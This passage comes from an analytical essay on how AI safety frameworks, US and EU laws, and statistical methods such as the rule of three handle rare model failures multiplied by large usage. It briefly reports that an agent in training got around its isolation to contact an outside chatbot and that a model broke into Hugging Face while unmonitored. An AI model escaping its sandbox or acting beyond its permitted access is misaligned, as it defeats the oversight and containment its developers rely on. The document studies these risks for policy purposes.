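Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have also relied on capability levels, which tie stronger safeguards to abilities that would make a model dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the two with ten others in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

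The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), for 780 scores in all. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, and two more then checked that scoring was consistent across companies.

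The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table shows the results for the four companies discussed here and the basis of each company's release rule.

| Company | Basis of the release rule in the version rated | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability level, with required safeguards | 34% | 21% |
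| OpenAI | Capability level, with required safeguards | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | Capability level, with safeguards | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | Failure rate per test query | 16% | 21% |

The most relevant criteria concern risk tolerance, which Stelling and colleagues define as the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25%. None published probability or severity scores for the scenarios in which its models might cause harm, so nobody could calculate the expected total harm from the documents. xAI scored no higher than the rest, even though it set two numerical limits. An answer rate measures how well safeguards work on a test, but a company still has to explain how much harm a given rate would allow.

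Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated limit would also make it obvious if the company later relaxed its standards. Several companies instead judge their risk against that of competitors, a form of marginal risk assessment, and the researchers warn that this could lower standards across the whole industry.

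Google DeepMind lost marks for discretionary wording, such as the statement that its framework "may be updated if deemed necessary". It did better on coverage, as the only company to include all four risk areas the study looked for. One of these was harmful manipulation, which OpenAI leaves to other policies. xAI added it to its own list in June 2026.

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less in private than it promises in public. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework for G42, the company that came third. The comparison is also going out of date, because Anthropic replaced its rated framework in February 2026 and xAI released a new one after that. A broader and more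 recent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. It would have scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes risk tolerance and the lowest of the four groups. A company could therefore improve in most areas by copying its peers, but none of them sets a good example on risk tolerance.

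### What readers can calculate from a system card

A release rule doesn't need to include a total if the developer publishes enough information for others to work one out, and the natural place for that information is the system card. Stelling and colleagues left system cards out of their ratings, partly because the cards vary in detail even between models from the same company. Some models have been released without a system card, including xAI's Grok 4, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

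To estimate a total, a reader needs the number of failures, the number of tests, how the developer chose the test prompts, and the expected exposure. Suppose a card reports unsafe answers to 0.1% of prompts. This could mean 1 failure in 1,000 tests or 100 in 100,000, and the larger test is much better evidence. If the prompts were ordinary conversations, the same rate would mean 100,000 unsafe answers a day in the running example, but the true number could be far smaller if the developer wrote the prompts to provoke failures.

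Developers also publish cards for individual models, but a product such as ChatGPT may run several models at once and replace them often. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published the results for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. It had published an update on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, less than three weeks earlier. Anyone estimating the rate of serious failures across the product would have to average the models' failure rates, weighted by each model's share of the traffic.

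Outsiders can't fill in missing figures by watching for failures themselves. As xAI pointed out in 2025, most people use AI in private, so third-party reports reveal less than they do on social media, where anyone can see a harmful post. Usually only the developer could count both the failures and the conversations.

### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a developer should have structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), describes the main requirements. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of training are accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews reflect this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority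 alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

The requirements that 凤凰网 lists do not include an expected number of failures. One requirement does address how harm spreads, saying that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers, so that they can undo the effects. Otherwise, a single faulty model could influence many later ones.

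The guidelines apply to training, while OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk covers the whole path to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the account in detail. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and prepares a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

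日本時事新聞 reports no expected total of failures among the conditions for passing a review, so a reviewer could follow every step it describes without multiplying a failure rate by a volume. OpenAI does treat scale as a reason for caution. It justifies strict controls on research partly by the large number of actions that a model takes in training without a person checking each one. It also expects public release to suddenly increase the number and variety of users and tasks. The reviews therefore consider exposure qualitatively, and OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to it.

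Some of the new controls reduce the total anyway by shortening the time in which failures can pile up. On September 20 an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the work. The company can now halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. If a faulty update made the public assistant in the running example fail seriously in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, about 104 serious failures would occur in two and a half hours and fewer than one in 35 seconds.

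### Why a company might leave out the total

Developers understand how small failure rates add up, and company researchers did much of the work on forecasting failures at scale. Jones, Tong and several of their co-authors were at Anthropic when they wrote their paper on predicting rare failures from small tests, and OpenAI's Codex replays are an example of deployment simulation. But the published rules don't require that the managers who approve a release be given such a forecast, or set a predicted failure level above which they must refuse.

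Release rules may leave out volume partly because a developer can measure a capability or a test failure rate before release, but doesn't yet know how many people will use the model or for what. But that uncertainty is a reason to use a range of volumes, or to set a limit and revisit it as traffic grows. Companies that plan their computing capacity already have to forecast demand.

Incentives are another possible cause. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A company that announced it would accept 3,650 serious failures a year would also draw public criticism. Vague language avoids both risks, and competition gives companies a reason to keep their freedom to release quickly. A company might therefore leave out the total even if it has estimated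 it correctly.

Confidentiality could be a better reason for the same omissions. In 2025, xAI reserved the right to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. Exact failure rates might help attackers find weak points, and traffic figures are useful to competitors. These risks are a reason to keep some numbers from the public, but a weaker reason to leave out a requirement to calculate them, since a company could commit to making an internal estimate and showing it only to auditors.

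OpenAI's stated reason, its focus on catastrophe, is the most substantial. If one success by one attacker could kill thousands of people, counting small failures may distract from preventing that success. Yet the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how much the model is used. If 1 in every million restricted answers in the table above led to a catastrophe, the running example would have about a 1.4% chance of causing at least one in a year. If use grew tenfold, the chance would be almost 14%, even with the same capabilities and the same rate of restricted answers. A focus on catastrophe therefore justifies leaving minor failures out of a release rule, but not leaving out volume.

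The only clear admission of misjudgment among these events concerns capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The best candidate for a misjudgment of scale is xAI's 2025 framework. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but accepted or rejected models on two test percentages without connecting them to deaths or damage. However, it may have picked those tests because they were ready to use, and it planned to add others. Only internal records could show whether anyone at xAI had multiplied the answer rate by Grok's traffic before settling on 1 in 20.

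## What laws and regulators count

Governments could require developers to estimate the total harm that company release rules leave out. Whether a law does this depends largely on how it defines the harm that developers must look for. California and New York define it as a single large event. Under European Union law, the number of people a model reaches also counts, but the law sets no limit on total harm.

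### California's single-incident rule

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way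 that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The assistant in the running example causes 3,650 serious failures a year. If each one injures one person, the yearly total is about 70 times California's threshold, but none of the injuries counts. Each is a separate incident with one victim, and the act's list of things the model must have done does not include bad medical advice. Because of that list, deleting the words "single incident" from the act would not make the injuries count.

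The single-incident wording matters when the harm is one the act lists. Suppose unsupervised AI agents steal $1,000 from each of 2 million people over a year. Theft is on the list, and the total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. A court might call the thefts a single incident if one coordinated operation took all the money, but if they were unrelated, the largest incident would be a $1,000 loss. The act does not define "incident", so it is unclear which harms count as one.

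Another exclusion covers risks from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It would apply equally whether an assistant repeated a poison recipe from a library book to one person or to 100,000.

Exposure still matters indirectly, because the chance of at least one large event rises with use. A developer that assesses this chance carefully would have to consider how many people will use the model. But under the act, companies set thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for its expected harm. The report they publish with each new model must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the expected number of users.

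The definition of catastrophic risk also affects other parts of the act. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and employees who work on the most serious incidents are protected from retaliation if they report a substantial public danger resulting from one. An employee who told the attorney general that the invented assistant would injure 3,650 people a year could not rely on that protection, and would instead need evidence that the company had broken this act or another law.

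California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. An injury to one person is enough to qualify if it results from a loss of control over the model, or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report that combines information about these incidents, but the report will not cover ordinary bad advice.

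Lawmakers had information about the wider problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a September hearing, has a separate category for risks from widespread deployment. For example, if hospitals and banks all depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt a whole sector. The analysis also lists unreliable answers among the problems that have already had real-world effects. The bill's omission of dispersed harm therefore looks more like a choice than an oversight.

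The committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and lists further cuts that the sponsors made to satisfy opponents. One cut limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This reduces paperwork, but it also means the state won't receive reports of near misses in those categories, which would help it estimate how often serious failures are likely to occur.

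California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to initiate any change to the single-incident rule itself.

### How New York adopted the same rule

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. It did not contain the single-incident wording, so read literally, it would have allowed the state to add up separate injuries from one model.

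The harm still had to come from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct also had to be something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The advice in the running example would probably have fallen outside this definition, unless a court thought a human who gave it would be criminally reckless. The thefts by unsupervised agents would have been much more likely to count.

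The definition also had more force than California's, because a large developer could not deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company might therefore have needed to estimate the total harm of the listed kinds before it could lawfully release a model.

Lawmakers soon replaced that version. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which it defines in almost the same words as California's law. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary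 by the law firm Cooley, notes that the new text specifies harm from a single incident.

The amendment lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 51, so one disaster can qualify more easily. But separate injuries can no longer add up to a qualifying harm, however many there are. The new transparency requirements do not include the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also gave its new AI office a broader task than California gave its Department of Technology. From 2028, the office must include in its yearly report any updates to the law that it recommends, so it could propose counting accumulated harm.

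### Reach in European law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to something such as public health or safety. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles, adds that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach.

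The injuries in the running example seem to fit the parts of the systemic risk definition about reach and public health. But the developer could argue that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models also give bad medical advice and may do so more often. A failure can reach a billion people and still not be a systemic risk if it doesn't depend on the model being unusually capable. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be "net new" excludes the same injuries for a similar reason.

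The number of users can also determine which models the law covers. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings it under the rules on systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate other models if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this decision, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of registered end-users. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it.

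Recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests that the general threshold could reflect how many people a model may affect, but the current threshold measures only training computation. A heavily trained model comes under the rules automatically, even if it has few users. A lightly trained model with 100 million users comes under them only if it shows high-impact capabilities in other ways or the Commission designates it.

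Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, sets out how companies should identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. When identifying risks, companies consider whether a risk grows with the model's reach, and the code lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the possible sources of risk.

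Companies must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, either with numbers or with a label such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they normally sort models into tiers. These must be based on capabilities and may also include an estimate of the risk. A company has to consider its earlier findings and justify its decision, but it can do both without calculating how many injuries to expect.

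The code is stronger on changes after release. A company must update its report on a model if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of a material change in how people use the model. If traffic grew tenfold, the company might have to justify its decision again. Neither American law has an equivalent rule.

The EU's incident rules also make it possible to count small-scale harms after they occur. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, even if an AI system caused it only indirectly. Companies that follow the code must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to health within 15 days. They can combine several similar incidents in one report.

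If all the injuries in the running example fell under these rules and the developer knew about every one, it would report about 150 every 15 days. Officials could add these up to get the yearly total of 3,650. In practice they would receive far fewer reports, because the developer would not hear of most injuries. Under the code, companies should look for incidents in police reports, the news and social media, which are more likely to mention one dramatic death than hundreds of ordinary injuries.

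The table summarises the differences between these laws.

| Law | Harm that counts | Must it come from one incident? | Where the number of users matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | No | Not mentioned |
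| RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Yes | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act and its code | Systemic risk, with no minimum number of victims | No | Defining and identifying risks, and designating models |

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, imposes its strictest duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the law on August 31, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. CyberInsider reports that its new duties include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Such harm can build up across millions of users without any single disaster. The EU's most direct requirement that OpenAI examine this harm therefore comes from a law on online services,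 and it applies because of how many people use ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI combined the definitions

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both Californian and European requirements, systemic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage "arising from a single incident". OpenAI has thus used California's rule in a document that also serves as the public summary of its European framework, though the wording omits the serious injuries that California counts alongside deaths.

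The definition covers "severe harm" in general and gives the 50 deaths as one example, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. But the framework currently covers only four categories of risk, the same four that the European code requires every company to examine: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Californian list of crimes appears under loss of control. Dangerous medical advice has no obvious place in any of the categories.

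Of the four categories, harmful manipulation is the most likely to consist of many small effects. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for harm that accumulates, since a campaign may become visible only across many conversations, but the company may then release a model before anyone has estimated the total harm.

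OpenAI could account for exposure under its framework when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, because it then considers both the scale and the probability of harm. However, the risk tiers it reviews for this decision mostly describe what a model can do. The framework doesn't state how many deaths or injuries per year would be acceptable.

### The case for a narrow law

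There are good reasons to keep dispersed harm out of a law about catastrophes. If California dropped the single-incident rule and the list of causes, and counted all serious injuries over a year, the invented assistant would pass the threshold in less than a week. To stay at 50 injuries a year over 36.5 billion conversations, it could fail no more than once in 730 million conversations. Almost any popular assistant might then count as a catastrophic risk, and officials could no longer use the label to find the models most likely to cause a disaster. A law on accumulated harm would need a different threshold, and probably some way to weigh the harm against the benefits.

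Other laws can deal with dispersed harm. SB 53 leaves existing duties and legal remedies in place, as did the original RAISE Act. Someone injured by an assistant may be able to sue under product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm from a defective product. Consumer protection law may apply to a company that misleads customers about safety. SB 53 stops cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but because "catastrophic risk" is a narrow term, cities and counties have more room to make rules about other harms.

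Liability can make a company take the total number of injuries into account even if no law requires it to calculate that total. If the invented company had to pay $500,000 for each of its 3,650 injuries a year, it would owe about $1.8 billion annually, and that amount would rise in proportion to the number of injuries. But if only 1 victim in 100 won compensation, the company would pay about $18 million, or $5,000 per injury. Many victims may never realise that an assistant contributed to their injury, and those who do must prove it.

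The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have harmonised rules on the burden of proof in such cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that no replacement is under consideration. The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, but the withdrawal weakens the argument that other laws will cover whatever the AI Act does not.

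Expanding California's definition might not achieve much by itself either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, points out that the act does not require a company to reduce even a catastrophic risk it has identified. If dispersed injuries counted as catastrophic, developers would have to describe how they manage the risk of such injuries and would face penalties for breaking their own, possibly weak, commitments.

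The defence therefore justifies a separate rule for catastrophes, but it leaves all other harm to liability law, and lawsuits don't give regulators a reliable count of that harm. Lawmakers could get a reliable count by separately requiring the largest developers to estimate and report serious injuries, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

### How officials weigh the number of people at risk

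Officials would also have to use such an estimate well. Some evidence on how they weigh numbers of people comes from Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) examined cleanup decisions at 130 sites to see whether they reflected efficiency, mistaken perceptions of risk or politics.

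They found that political factors and biases in risk perception largely explained the level of risk regulators aimed for. The decisions showed signs of anchoring, which means relying too heavily on an initial figure, and of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Regulators also did not distinguish between risks to people already living near a site and risks to those who might be exposed in future. A site with many current residents could therefore get the same treatment as one with none.

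The Superfund law required the EPA to base its decisions on the risk to an individual, according to a review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. In the review's example, two sites would each cost $200 million to clean up. At site A, 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting cancer, and at site B, 40,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The EPA would clean up site A first because the individual risk is higher there, even though the expected number of cancers is 1 at site A and 4 at site B. Cleaning up site A would cost $200 million for each cancer avoided, compared with $50 million at site B.

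*How costly is “clean”?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999), a companion study of 150 sites, estimated that most cleanups would prevent fewer than 0.1 cancer cases each, at a cost of more than $100 million per case avoided. The economists estimated expected cases from information about the sites, so missing data alone doesn't explain the neglect of population size.

Despite these results, the officials may have understood the arithmetic, since an official who follows a rule about individual risk will ignore population size even after calculating the total correctly. There is also a moral argument for the rule, because each person at site A faces ten times the danger of a person at site B and may deserve protection first, even though few others share the risk. But this argument doesn't justify counting hypothetical residents as much as real ones.

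A regulator that applied the same rule to AI could make a much larger mistake, because the number of users varies so widely. Suppose a specialist assistant has 10,000 users, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury in a year. The assistant in the running example has 10 million heavy users, each with a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,700. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would deal with the specialist assistant first, although it injures about 10 people a year and the larger one injures 3,650.

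The Superfund studies cover one American programme in the last century, and the officials who will handle AI incident reports work under different rules. Under the European texts, at least, the number of people a system reaches matters. But Superfund populations were small enough to count house by house, while a regulator of AI will usually depend on the developer for the number of people exposed.

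## Estimating a failure rate too small to show up in tests

Calculating the expected number of failures requires a failure rate, which is hard to measure for rare failures because most tests find none. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the rate but doesn't prove that it is zero. To estimate rates below that limit, researchers have sampled the same prompts many times and extrapolated from the prompts that came closest to failing.

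### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests m conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm) when p is small. A high failure rate would make a clean test very unlikely, so the developer can rule high rates out. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

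e^(−pm) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives pm = 2.996, or almost exactly 3, and therefore

upper bound ≈ 3 / m

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to the running example, with its 100 million conversations a day.

| Clean test conversations (m) | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
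| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A test of 1 million conversations without a serious failure is still compatible with 300 serious failures a day, 30 times as many as the assistant actually has. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the developer needs about 30 million conversations without a serious failure, roughly seven hours of the assistant's traffic.

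The failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would show no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

An assistant that only just meets the target will usually fail a test this strict. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10 million, 30 million conversations contain three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. To have a 90% chance of no failures in the test, the assistant would have to fail no more than about once in 285 million conversations.

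A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a safe assistant. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/m after one failure in m conversations and 6.3/m after two, so two failures in 63 million conversations also give an upper bound of 1 in 10 million. An assistant that fails once in 50 million conversations would have a 55% chance of passing a test of 30 million conversations that allows no failures, and an 87% chance of passing the 63 million conversation test that allows up to two.

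The rule of three works only if the test conversations resemble real ones, their outcomes are independent, and the developer recognises every failure. It also applies only to a single attempt. If a developer tested 20 versions of an assistant, all with failure rates at the bound, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would show no failures by luck. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same conversations until none fail learns little about the failure rate in new conversations.

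### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah is running a pilot in which physicians check an AI system less closely as it treats more patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the system, an app from Nolla Health that prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500, the app issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

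If each patient receives one prescription and the physicians find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% from the first stage and about 0.6% from the second. The second result would still be compatible with 6 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. If 1 prescription in 10,000 caused a serious reaction, there would be a 95% chance that none of 500 patients had one.

The early stages are much better at detecting common errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, a physician would object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no objections would be less than 2%. Some objections would reflect a difference of opinion rather than a mistake, so the rate of disagreement doesn't measure how often the system causes harm.

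Nolla's pilot also limits how much damage an undetected error can do. The app chooses from preapproved treatments, offers no oral medication and does not treat severe acne. The weekly reviews will also add evidence. If physicians checked 50 prescriptions a week for 40 weeks and found no errors, those reviews alone would lower the upper bound to 0.15%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) largely preserves the right of physically harmed patients to seek compensation and states that Utah's permission is not an endorsement of the technology.

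In a related Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the pharmacy receives the prescription. They must then agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, only a random sample is checked each month.

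These pass marks apply only to agreement in the sample, so the true rate of disagreement can be higher than they allow. The system could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 3.6%, and the second with nine, which puts it at about 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, Legion would need about 300 decisions in a row with no disagreements, or a larger sample with only a few.

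Such pass marks can still stop a system with frequent problems. In a third Utah pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew common medications, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from these physicians. A system with 91% agreement would almost certainly fail Legion's first stage.

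Legion must also send the state monthly figures on accepted and denied renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients. Utah therefore knows both the number of requests handled and the number of known failures, while regulators of general-purpose assistants rarely have both.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. If a prompt triggers a failure in 2% of attempts, three attempts will all be safe 94% of the time, but a hundred will all be safe only 13% of the time.

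*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapted this idea from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to make hidden faults appear sooner. The main experiment used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety benchmark, five from each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. Both runs used the models' least random setting. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers.

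Two of the models had almost the same benchmark score. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, scored 0.978 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the longer run, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater multiplied these rates by 100,000 queries to get an expected number of failures. The table shows that the difference between the models depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

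| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse clearly | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of its answers, while Gemma produced none but often failed to refuse clearly. A developer worried about dangerous instructions would use the first row, and one worried about an unreliable product might use the last.

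The number of attempts can't explain the whole gap between the benchmark scores and the later failure rates. Three attempts at each of 90 prompts estimate the same average as 100 attempts, only less precisely. The benchmark scores a safe answer as 1 and a failure to refuse clearly as 0.5. Scored this way, Gemma's answers in the longer run would have averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.978 on the benchmark. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference this large, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as how the grader applied its labels. The results show how to turn a failure rate into a count, but they are weak evidence that ordinary benchmarks miss most failures because they use too few attempts.

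Repeated attempts improve the estimate of each prompt's failure rate, but they can't reveal failures on untested prompts. If 1 in every 1,000 prompts always triggers a failure, a set of 90 prompts will include none of those prompts 91% of the time, no matter how often the developer samples each one. Broadwater found that the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That many attempts is reasonable for failure rates of several percent, but 50 attempts at a prompt that fails once in 10,000 will almost always produce no failures.

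The counts also apply only to the kind of query tested, so multiplying the rates by an assistant's whole traffic would give a meaningless total, as with xAI's honesty test. Broadwater says the rates depend on the prompts and settings, and calls the multiplication a first approximation that leaves out correlated failures and users who adapt.

Broadwater's cost figures suggest that computing isn't always the main obstacle to a large test. At the prices in the study, generating and grading 11,250 answers would cost about $0.95, so 30 million would cost roughly $2,500. These were short answers from a small model. Even if long conversations with a large model cost a thousand times as much, the total would be about $2.5 million, which the largest developers could afford. Finding 30 million realistic conversations and grading them accurately enough are harder, though a developer can replay past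 conversations.

### Extrapolating from near misses

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three uses only the number of queries and leaves out how close the model came to failing. Two models may both pass 1,000 queries even though one came close to failing on several of them and the other never did. Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast failures among many more queries than they test.

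The measure of a near miss is its elicitation probability, the chance that any one response to a fixed query shows the failure, estimated by sampling the model repeatedly. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe in a single attempt. If queries like it are common enough, some will produce failures after release.

Repeated sampling can measure this chance, but it is slow when the chance is tiny. For most of their experiments, the researchers chose a specific harmful answer and calculated how likely the model was to write it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the chosen answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This requires running the model only once per query, even if the answer would appear less than once in a billion attempts.

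The forecast then has five steps:

1. **Collect test queries.** The developer draws m queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. **Measure each query.** For each one, the developer finds the elicitation probability, p.
3. **Convert the probabilities to scores.** The score is ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. It rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
4. **Fit a line.** The developer takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. An ordinary least-squares fit gives the line log(share) = aψ + b.
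5. **Extend the line.** To forecast the riskiest of n queries, the developer sets the share to 1/n, reads off the score, and converts it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

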